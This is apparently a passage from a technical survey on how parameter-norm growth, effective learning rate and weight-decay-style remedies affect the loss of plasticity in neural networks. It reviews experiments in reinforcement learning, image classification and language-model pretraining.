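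Lyle and colleagues closed the gap by adding an explicit schedule to NaP that lowered the learning rate linearly from $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ over the first half of training. On several games the agent with this schedule clearly beat the one with freely growing weights, and across 57 games it had the best overall scores of the four versions tested. Agents whose rate fell quickly made fast early progress and then levelled off, while those whose rate fell over the whole run started slowly and often improved sharply near the end. It seems that on many games, some part of the task can be learned only once the rate is low enough.

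A low learning rate can be necessary when rewards are noisy. Suppose an agent estimates the average reward by moving its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new sample. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$. This is 0.23 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.07 at $\eta = 0.01$, so the slower learner is three times as precise. But if the true average changes, the faster learner covers 90% of the distance to the new average in 22 steps, while the slower one takes 229.

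Norm growth can therefore help a network by reducing noise on a task it has mostly learned, then harm it by slowing the start of the next one. Lyle and colleagues suggest this is why weight decay often hurts value-based agents, since keeping the norm small stops the effective rate from falling far enough. The harm is hard to spot on a single game, where a shrinking rate may look like an improvement, and it shows when a new task arrives and nothing brings the rate back up.

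### Raising the rate again

If a network can't learn something new because its effective learning rate is too low, raising the rate should restore that ability. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* with a technique they call re-warming. They hold the norm constant, as in NaP, and periodically raise the learning rate before letting it fall again. Most of their results concern how well networks generalise after early training on other data, which is a broader kind of plasticity than the ability to fit the training set.

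They began with grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get unseen examples right. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs. When they periodically rescaled the weights to keep the norm roughly constant, the network generalised quickly for every random seed. When they let the norm vary, the network needed strong weight decay to do the same, and the learning rate had a stronger effect than the decay. So grokking does not require a shrinking norm, but it does seem to depend on updates being large enough relative to the weights.

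They could also trigger grokking late in training. After several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, raising the rate to 0.01 made the network generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

When layer normalization was added to the same transformer, keeping the norm constant made the network fail completely to generalise. The normalization made the inputs to the attention head larger, so the softmax concentrated its attention and became hard to train. A network whose weights can shrink can recover by making its queries and keys smaller, but the projection prevented this. Applying weight decay to the normalization layers' scales solved the problem. Fixing the norm can therefore leave a network stuck with a saturated softmax, even while it keeps the effective learning rate steady.

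The next experiment required networks to replace features they had already learned. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on the full dataset for another 70. Networks that start on a small subset usually end up less accurate on test images. With a constant norm and a second cycle of high learning rates, the networks reached the same final accuracy whatever fraction they had started on. With the same cycle but growing weights, final accuracy still depended on the starting fraction, and the features changed noticeably less in the second phase. Both groups took steps of similar length, so this is fairly direct evidence that the difference came from the ratio of step length to parameter norm.

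The results in Atari agents were more mixed. For Rainbow with one update every four game steps, repeatedly raising the learning rate beat both a constant rate and periodic resets of the network. But a single gradual decay reached about the same final scores, so most of the benefit probably came from spending enough time at the right rates. In DQN agents that made many more updates per game step, cycling the rate raised scores in several games but caused instability in others, such as Seaquest. Stopping after ten cycles and continuing at a low rate gave large and consistent gains.

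Frequent updates also make the problem worse in continuous-control agents. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, studied CrossQ, an agent that uses batch normalization. The weights of its network for estimating future reward grew much faster with five updates per environment step than with one, and the extra updates did not reliably help. They then projected two of the network's layers to a norm of 1 after every update, which holds the effective learning rate steady. The modified agent improved reliably with more updates across 25 simulated control tasks. However, they also cut the learning rate tenfold and added target networks, which are slowly changing copies that provide the training targets, so the projection may not account for all of the improvement.

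### Language models

The best quantitative evidence on the effective learning rate comes from language models trained on fixed data. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) defined the effective learning rate of each weight matrix as the learning rate divided by the matrix's norm. They examined whether the parameter norm affects the loss other than by changing this ratio.

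The experiment recorded the effective learning rate of a reference run at every step. Three other runs used quite different learning rates, one rising steadily, one falling and one oscillating. Rescaling the weights at each step kept the effective learning rate of these runs equal to that of the reference run. All four runs had the same initial weights and data order.

The loss curves nearly coincided. The average gap in loss from the reference run was between 0.0018 and 0.0026 in a model with 124 million parameters, and between 0.0030 and 0.0041 in one with 586 million parameters. Changing only the random seed for the smaller model's initial weights moved the loss by 0.011 on average, and changing the order of the data moved it by 0.016. Across 26 comparisons, with three optimizers and several architectures and datasets, every gap stayed below 0.005.

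The same approach explains most of what weight decay does in these models. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a weight decay of 0.1 and another with none, and their losses diverged when the learning rates were the same. When they adjusted only the learning rate of the model without decay, so that its effective rate matched the other model's, the gap in loss shrank to 0.0048. They also tested Hyperball, a method that fixes the norms of both the weight matrices and their updates, from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Combined with the Muon optimizer, Hyperball reached the same loss as weight decay with 20 to 30% fewer training tokens. Liu and colleagues reproduced Hyperball's loss to within 0.0012, after a short initial period, by matching its effective rate. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.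 It reproduced the behaviour of this kind of optimizer by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule, and it attributes the gains to a larger effective rate early in training.

A predictive test went further. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula that splits the loss at step $k$ into three parts:

$$L_k = L_\infty + S(t_k) + N_k.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that training cannot remove. $S$ is what the model has yet to learn, and it falls as $t_k$, the sum of the learning rates so far, grows. $N_k$ is noise from recent steps, and it increases with the square of the learning rate. They fitted this formula to runs without Hyperball and used it to predict runs with it. The typical error was 0.251 with ordinary learning rates and 0.021 with effective ones.

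The formula also explains why models with weight decay often start with a higher loss than models without it and finish with a lower one. Decay keeps the weights small, so the effective rate stays high and the model learns faster. The higher rate also adds noise, which hides the gain until the rate falls. Liu and colleagues then made the norm follow that of a model with weight decay for most of training and grow faster near the end. The final loss was lower still, because the growing norm reduced the effective rate at the right time.

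Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, so the algebra does not guarantee these results, and Liu and colleagues do not know why the match is so close. The average gap rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052 when they removed the normalization of queries and keys, and to 0.0184 when they also fixed the learnable scales in the other normalization layers. Fixing the scales makes the network more scale-invariant, so exact scale invariance cannot be the reason for the match. Rapid changes in the learning rate and norm also widened the gap, even when their ratio stayed constant. Models with the same loss curve may still differ in their weights or in what they can learn next. These runs show that the norm acts through the effective learning rate during ordinary training, but none of them switched to a new task, so they did not test plasticity.

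Norm growth often seems to make a learning-rate schedule steeper than its designer intended. In one experiment in *HyperTransfer* (2026), the nominal learning rate fell to 0.1 of its peak, while the measured effective rate fell to about 0.047 of its peak. That measurement also includes changes in the size of the optimizer's updates, so the norm may not account for the whole difference. A model that goes on to new data with a nominal rate at 0.1 of its peak may be learning at half the expected speed.

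### When the norm gets too small

Since a smaller norm means a higher effective learning rate, shrinking the weights too far should make training unstable. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, worked out where the limit lies for plain gradient descent. The sharpness in scale-invariant weights $w$ is $\rho/\|w\|^2$, where $\rho$ is the normalized sharpness. To keep it below the stability limit of $2/\eta$, the weights must satisfy

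$$\|w\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}}.$$

With $\rho = 200$, the smallest safe norm is 1 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2 at a learning rate of 0.04. The norm is safe exactly when the effective learning rate $\eta/\|w\|^2$ stays below $2/\rho$.

Weight decay can push the weights across this line. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* gives the effective learning rate as $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ when decay removes as much length as the steps add, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, this is 0.014, so each step turns the weights by a little under one degree. Raising the decay to 1 makes it 0.045. With plain gradient descent, the steps also get shorter as the network fits its data, so they may do little to offset the decay.

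Li and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with several strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay produced sudden spikes in the loss when the networks used batch or layer normalization, but none when they had no normalization layers. The spikes coincided with periods in which a layer's norm stayed below a closely related limit, which uses the curvature along the gradient. Brief dips below that limit often caused no spike, so they filtered those out before comparing. Stronger decay also led to more spikes in a 50-layer residual network and in a transformer with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Exempting the transformer's feed-forward layers from decay reduced the spikes and lowered the loss.

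The transformer experiments used decay strengths of 0.5 and 1, well above the 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used in their language-model runs. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, which the transformer did not use. The spikes occurred on fixed datasets and are a different failure from loss of plasticity, but they limit how far one can shrink the weights of a normalized network to preserve plasticity.

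### Losing plasticity at a constant norm

A constant norm does not guarantee that every part of a weight matrix keeps learning at a useful speed. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) point out in *SingularClip* that a matrix that stretches a few directions strongly and almost flattens the rest also weakens the gradients that pass back through it along the flattened directions. The network will be slow to learn a new task that depends on those directions, regardless of the layer's overall effective learning rate.

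To isolate this effect, they initialised networks for MNIST whose weight matrices had $d$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest close to 0.00001, then rescaled all the matrices to the same norm. The smaller $d$ was, the more steps the network took to fit its training images. For a simplified two-layer linear network with norms held at 1, they also proved a lower bound on the time needed to learn a task that relies on the directions with the smallest singular values. The bound grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, so each tenfold increase in that ratio adds about the same amount to the bound.

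Their remedy periodically clips every singular value into a fixed range, between 1/2 and 2 in their supervised experiments. This also limits the norm, which keeps the effective learning rate from decaying very far. On five sequences of image tasks, three of them with random labels, clipping beat every method they compared it with, including NaP and normalization layers alone. They measured training accuracy averaged over each task, which favors fast learning. Periodic resets kept plasticity but discarded what the network had learned, and the remaining methods either declined from task to task or levelled off early.

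## Does limiting the norm preserve plasticity?

Limiting the parameter norm usually preserves plasticity in networks that learn a long series of artificial image tasks. It also helps some reinforcement-learning agents that make many updates per game step. It did not help an ordinary Atari agent, and language models have lost plasticity despite a standard amount of weight decay. Even when limiting the norm works, we can rarely tell how the large norm reduced plasticity, because shrinking the weights also changes several other things.

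### Layer normalization and an L2 penalty

An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, and its gradient, $2\lambda\theta$, pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay instead shrinks each weight directly, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. The two are nearly equivalent under plain gradient descent but differ greatly under Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size. If a weight gets no gradient except the penalty's, Adam soon moves it towards zero in steps of about the learning rate, however weak the penalty is.

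With a learning rate of 0.0001, an L2 penalty of $10^{-5}$ brings a weight of 0.1 in a dead unit to zero in roughly 1,000 steps. Weight decay with a strength of 0.1 takes 100,000 steps to shrink the same weight to 37% of its size. The strengths of the two remedies are therefore not directly comparable.

Lyle and colleagues combined a penalty of $10^{-5}$ with layer normalization before every nonlinear function. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network on 20 CIFAR-10 tasks, for 1.5 million steps in total. At each task switch, they applied a new random transformation, such as scrambling the pixels or redrawing the labels, to half or all of the images. In one version, each task also added a class to the dataset. Accuracy tended to improve over the sequence, so the networks kept their plasticity and benefited from earlier tasks.

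Twenty tasks may be too few for norm growth to do harm, so a longer test is more informative. The sweep of penalty strengths described earlier ran for 200 tasks of 200,000 steps each, or 40 million steps in total. At the end, the $10^{-5}$ penalty still preserved plasticity in fully connected networks. Lyle and colleagues concede that L2 penalties prevent extreme norms but make learning slower.

A hard limit on the norm was worse, as networks learned more slowly when each layer's weights were rescaled to their initial norm. This may be because a network without normalization layers can easily lower its cross-entropy loss by increasing the size of its weights, which a fixed norm prevents. Normalize-and-Project, which adds normalization layers before rescaling the weights, did little harm to performance on data that do not change.

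### Agents with few and many updates

L2 penalties did not help on Atari. Lyle and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on every fifth game in alphabetical order, using C51, an agent that predicts the whole distribution of its future reward. The penalties tended to interfere with learning, while layer normalization clearly improved the agent. On Seaquest, a penalty of $10^{-7}$ slightly slowed weight growth without hurting performance.

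This failure is weak evidence against the norm hypothesis. The Seaquest agent's weights never came close to a harmful size, so the penalty had little to fix. The penalty may also have prevented the decline in the effective learning rate that some Atari agents need. However, the norm measurement covers only one game, and the weights of Rainbow agents grew substantially.

Limiting the weights did help agents that updated more often. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) start each layer with weights drawn uniformly between $-s$ and $s$. After every training step, they set any weight outside the range from $-\kappa s$ to $\kappa s$ to the nearest limit. In a layer with 784 inputs, $s$ is about 0.036, so $\kappa = 2$ leaves a weight of 0.05 unchanged and reduces a weight of 0.2 to 0.071. With this $\kappa$, the norm of a large layer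 cannot exceed about 3.5 times its starting value.

DQN and Rainbow were trained on several Atari games for 10 million frames, with one update per environment step, ten times the default rate. Both did poorly without clipping and much better with it. Neither was trained with an L2 penalty, so the comparison does not show whether one would have worked as well at this update rate.

Kastner and colleagues saw a similar dependence on update frequency in SAC, an agent for continuous control, when they clipped the singular values of its weight matrices every 200,000 environment steps. The unmodified agent did better than the clipped one with one update per step, but much worse than agents with clipping or periodic resets with four or eight. A remedy for lost plasticity also does some harm, so it helps overall only if the network would otherwise lose much plasticity.

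### Penalties towards the initial weights

An L2 penalty pulls weights towards zero, although a network with all its weights at zero cannot learn well. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, pull them towards their initial values $\theta_0$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

This penalty, called L2 Init, can revive a dead ReLU unit, which shrinking the weights cannot do. Suppose a unit's pre-activation on some input was 1 at initialization and is now −4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's incoming weights is zero, so only the penalty moves them. If the unit's inputs have not changed, the pre-activation becomes positive again once the weights have moved more than 80% of the way back to their initial values.

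Kumar and colleagues found that L2 Init preserved plasticity more consistently than an ordinary L2 penalty, resets of inactive units, shrink-and-perturb or changes to the architecture. They tested the methods on five sequences of tasks, including permuted MNIST, random labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and pairs of ImageNet classes. They measured accuracy during each task, so a network that learned faster scored higher.

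Both penalties reduced the average weight magnitude, but only L2 Init kept the effective rank of the features high. Smaller weights therefore cannot explain why L2 Init was better. This fits the results of Robine and colleagues on the growing CIFAR-100 benchmark, where a penalty towards the initial weights did well but left the network with comparatively large weights.

A penalty towards a different random set of weights worked less well than one towards the network's own initial weights. A related method, the 2-Wasserstein penalty, penalizes only changes from the initial distribution of the weights. Klein and colleagues describe it as L2 Init applied after sorting the parameters by value. If two weights start at 1 and −2 and later swap values, the L2 Init penalty is $18\lambda$ and the 2-Wasserstein penalty is zero. The 2-Wasserstein penalty therefore lets individual weights move far from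 their initial values, as learning often requires.

### Keeping features and forgetting labels

Penalties that pull weights towards a fixed point also erase useful weights. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on streams of images in which the network saw each example once and the labels were shuffled among the classes every 2,500 steps. Only the labels changed, so a network could keep its features and relearn which label goes with which class. L2 Init and shrink-and-perturb maintained their accuracy over the stream, but only clipping kept improving. They attribute this to clipping letting weights move freely within the permitted range.

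Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, found that pulling weights towards zero can work even better if it is applied to the right ones. They treat weight decay as a way of forgetting. If a weight loses a fraction $\lambda$ of its size at each step, it retains the effect of an update for about $1/\lambda$ steps. A single decay rate therefore suits a network poorly if some weights encode lasting knowledge and others track changing targets.

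Their method, FADE, learns a separate rate for each weight. For a linear model with inputs $x_i$, prediction error $\delta$ (the target minus the prediction) and learning rate $\alpha$, the updates are

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \gamma_i + \theta_\lambda\,\delta\,x_i\,g_i, \qquad \lambda_i = e^{\gamma_i}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda_i)\,w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i.$$

Here $\theta_\lambda$ is the learning rate for the decay, and $g_i$ is a running estimate of how the weight would change if $\gamma_i$ rose. For a positive weight, $g_i$ is usually negative, since more decay makes the weight smaller. If the input is positive and the prediction was too low, the update lowers $\gamma_i$, so the weight decays more slowly.

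In one test, 5 of 20 inputs affected the target, and the effect of one of those five changed sign every 20 steps. FADE's decay rates settled at about 0.9 for the irrelevant inputs (a memory of about 1 step) and 0.02 for the relevant ones (about 50 steps). Its mean squared error was 1.65, compared with 2.73 for the best fixed decay and 3.63 with no decay.

Ramesh and colleagues apply FADE only to the last layer of a neural network. They tested it on a stream of 5 million handwritten characters in 47 classes, again with new label assignments every 2,500 steps. Stochastic gradient descent alone predicted 25.8% of labels correctly, and weight clipping raised this to 61.2%. FADE reached 80.7%, but a well-chosen fixed decay on only the last layer reached 80.1%, so most of the gain came from limiting decay to that layer. The adaptive rates mainly made the method less sensitive to the initial choice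 of decay.

That fixed rate was about 0.001 per step, so only 8% of a last-layer weight remains after 2,500 steps unless training replenishes it. The network loses most of its old label assignments during the next task but keeps its features. Decay probably helped here by clearing outdated information, which is not among the survey's four mechanisms. Smaller output weights also reduce the sharpness with respect to the earlier layers, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation.

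### Uneven growth

An L2 penalty on the whole network does not ensure that its layers stay in balance. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, treat each layer separately. After every training step they multiply the weights of layer $l$ by

$$c_l = \frac{\lambda\,\|W_l^{\text{init}}\| + (1-\lambda)\,\|W_l\|}{\|W_l\|},$$

which makes the new norm a weighted average of the initial and current norms. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a layer that began with a norm of 10 and has reached 20 shrinks to 19.9. If a training step can raise the squared norm by at most $B$, the norm cannot grow beyond $\|W_l^{\text{init}}\| + \sqrt{B}/\lambda$. For $B = 0.01$ that limit is 20.

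The method also rescales the biases, multiplying each by the factors of its own layer and all earlier ones. In a ReLU network without normalization layers, this multiplies all the outputs by the same number, so the predicted classes do not change. Oh and colleagues checked this by training networks for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and then rescaling them once. Accuracy stayed the same if they adjusted the biases this way and fell if they did not. After 50 more passes, the rescaled networks beat their earlier best accuracy, although the extra training may account for some of the gain.

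Soft Weight Rescaling gave the highest test accuracy when VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, was trained on the small photographs of TinyImageNet. It reached 43.5%, compared with 39.1% without regularization, 39.2% with an L2 penalty and 38.7% with L2 Init. In a smaller network with batch normalization on CIFAR-100, the L2 penalty did better, with 42.2% against 41.3%. These figures come from training on a single fixed task. The rescaled networks also did well when Oh and colleagues added training data in stages, but that experiment also measured test accuracy. The results are therefore evidence of better generalisation, but they don't establish whether the networks could still fit new targets.

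Growth can also be uneven within a single layer. Kastner and colleagues trained a convolutional network with weight decay on successive sets of random CIFAR-10 labels. Weight decay limited the norm, so the largest singular value in the first layer only tripled. But the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last, and the matrices passed increasingly weak gradients along some directions.

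SingularClip changes this ratio directly. Clipping singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01 to the range from 1/2 to 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, which lowers the condition number from 1,000 to 4. Clipping only the large values would leave a condition number of 200, and clipping only the small ones would not stop the norm from growing. Kastner and colleagues tested both one-sided versions, and the results supported clipping at both ends. They also proved that no matrix with singular values in the chosen range is closer to the original than the clipped matrix.

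This advantage showed up in BRO, an agent for simulated control tasks that normally resets its networks at set times. When Kastner and colleagues clipped the singular values at those times instead, the agent learned faster for about the first 800,000 environment steps. After that the two versions performed similarly.

### Weight decay in language models

The best evidence that weight decay helps realistic models learn comes from Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They pretrained models with the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures and 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only the strength of weight decay, from 0 to 10. Most models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount, and one group trained on 140. Han and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning datasets, five tests of language understanding and common sense,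 and one safety dataset.

The usual weight decay of 0.1 was never the best for later learning. The table lists the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss and the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning on the reasoning datasets.

| Models | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
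| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and a decay of 1.0 increased it to 2.706. The two models with stronger decay still did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with a decay of 0.1. Stronger decay also helped at three pretraining learning rates and, in a separate set of 216 fine-tuned models, across a range of fine-tuning settings.

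Han and colleagues offer three explanations. In models trained with stronger weight decay, a linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the representations. These models also had attention matrices of lower rank, and at a decay of 1.0 the rank of the combined query and key matrices fell by about half. Finally, the models overfitted their training data less. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations, and that they can call only the effect of weight decay itself causal, because nothing else differed between the models.

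Stronger decay lowered the parameter norm, but it also changed how the model trained for billions of tokens. Once decay balances growth in a scale-invariant layer, the effective learning rate is proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so raising the decay from 0.1 to 1 roughly triples it. The fourfold range of learning rates in the experiment changes it only by a factor of two. The models may have learned better features because their effective learning rate stayed high, rather than because they began fine-tuning with smaller weights. Rescaling the weights of a finished model before fine-tuning could separate these explanations, but Han and colleagues did not try it.

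They also use the word plasticity more broadly than is usual in this literature. They compared pretrained models with one another after fine-tuning, not with a freshly initialised network, so their measure includes the benefit of what each model learned in pretraining.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models on a repeating sequence of languages, all with the standard weight decay of 0.1, and every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. They suggest stronger decay or weight clipping but did not test either. Because every model had the same decay, we cannot tell from the study whether it delayed the decline.

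The two results are compatible, partly because they concern different stages of training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the point at which the decline began:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token tasks. It predicts that a model with a billion parameters starts to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The longest run by Han and colleagues covered 210 billion tokens with a larger model. The prediction extends well beyond the largest model in the fit, but it suggests that stronger decay improved models that were still far from losing plasticity. It may or may not prevent the later decline.

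### What a successful remedy proves

Klein and colleagues suggest that small norms help by keeping gradients small and the loss landscape smooth. But shrinking the weights can also bring tanh units out of saturation and raise the effective learning rate in networks with normalization layers. Weight decay also changes the structure of the gradients by shrinking the weights in directions that the current task does not use. If the network learns better when its norm is limited, any of these changes could be the reason.

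Elsayed and colleagues trained PPO agents with small tanh networks on simulated control tasks in which the ordinary agent's performance eventually collapsed. Agents trained with weight clipping kept improving. Clipping also lowered the parameter norm, reduced the share of saturated units and kept each update from changing the agent's behaviour too much. The improvement fits the saturation hypothesis, but the smaller policy changes alone could also explain it.

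Elsayed and colleagues prove that clipping limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes, and they describe this as a bound on sharpness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian instead measures how the loss curves as the weights change, so the theorem does not show that clipping worked by flattening the loss landscape.

To isolate a single route, an experiment has to change one quantity and hold the others fixed. Several experiments from earlier sections come close.

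| Experiment | What stays the same | What changes | Route it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle and colleagues restore the norm of a normalized network after each task | Outputs and weight directions | Length of the weights | Effective learning rate |
| Nakatsuka and Kubo give a poor learner its early slopes | Layer outputs and initial weights | Slopes of the units | Saturation |
| Nakatsuka and Kubo cap the weights in ELU and ReLU networks | The cap | Activation function | Saturation |
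| Kastner and colleagues start networks with uneven singular values | Norm of each weight matrix | Spread of the singular values | Weak gradients in some directions |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of sharpness. In one setting, though, restoring the norm gave evidence against sharpness as the cause, because the network recovered its plasticity while its loss became sharper. Uneven singular values are a cause that often accompanies norm growth but can occur without it.

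### Combined remedies

Lyle and colleagues found that the benefits of remedies for different mechanisms add up. They call this a Swiss cheese model, after the idea in accident prevention that every safeguard has holes, but several layers together let little through. They find the best remedy for each mechanism separately, then combine those remedies. With three mechanisms and five candidate remedies for each, this means testing 15 remedies instead of 125 combinations.

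Lyle and colleagues trained DQN agents to classify images for rewards over 500,000 steps, with and without layer normalization, an L2 penalty of $10^{-6}$ and a classification loss in place of regression. Agents with none of the three soon did no better than chance on probe tasks. Agents with a combination of the three did much better, and some learned the probes better than they had at the start of training.

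Two remedies can have additive benefits even if they act on the same cause. Suppose accuracy falls by one point for every unit of norm growth, and the norm has grown by 40. If a penalty removes 20 units of growth and clipping removes another 15, their benefits add up to 35 points. Remedies for separate causes can also have benefits that are not additive. If dead units and a low effective learning rate each halve a network's learning speed, the network learns at a quarter of its normal speed. Fixing either problem alone raises this to a half, a gain of a quarter, but fixing both gains three quarters, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

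Lyle and colleagues base their claim of independence on a different test. They call two mechanisms independent if, on some learning problem, one can still cause loss of plasticity when the other is completely prevented. This is a modest standard because it allows the mechanisms to interact. The wildlife-camera network with an L2 penalty but no layer normalization meets this standard, because its performance declined while its norm stayed under control.

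Their example in the other direction is harder to interpret. A convolutional network with layer normalization lost plasticity over a long sequence, while the same network with an added L2 penalty did not. Layer normalization limits the drift of pre-activations, but it also makes the effective learning rate fall as the weights grow. The penalty may therefore have fixed a problem that layer normalization helped create.

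Targets with a large mean are a clearer example of a cause separate from norm growth, because neither an L2 penalty nor layer normalization was enough on its own to prevent the loss of plasticity in DQN agents.
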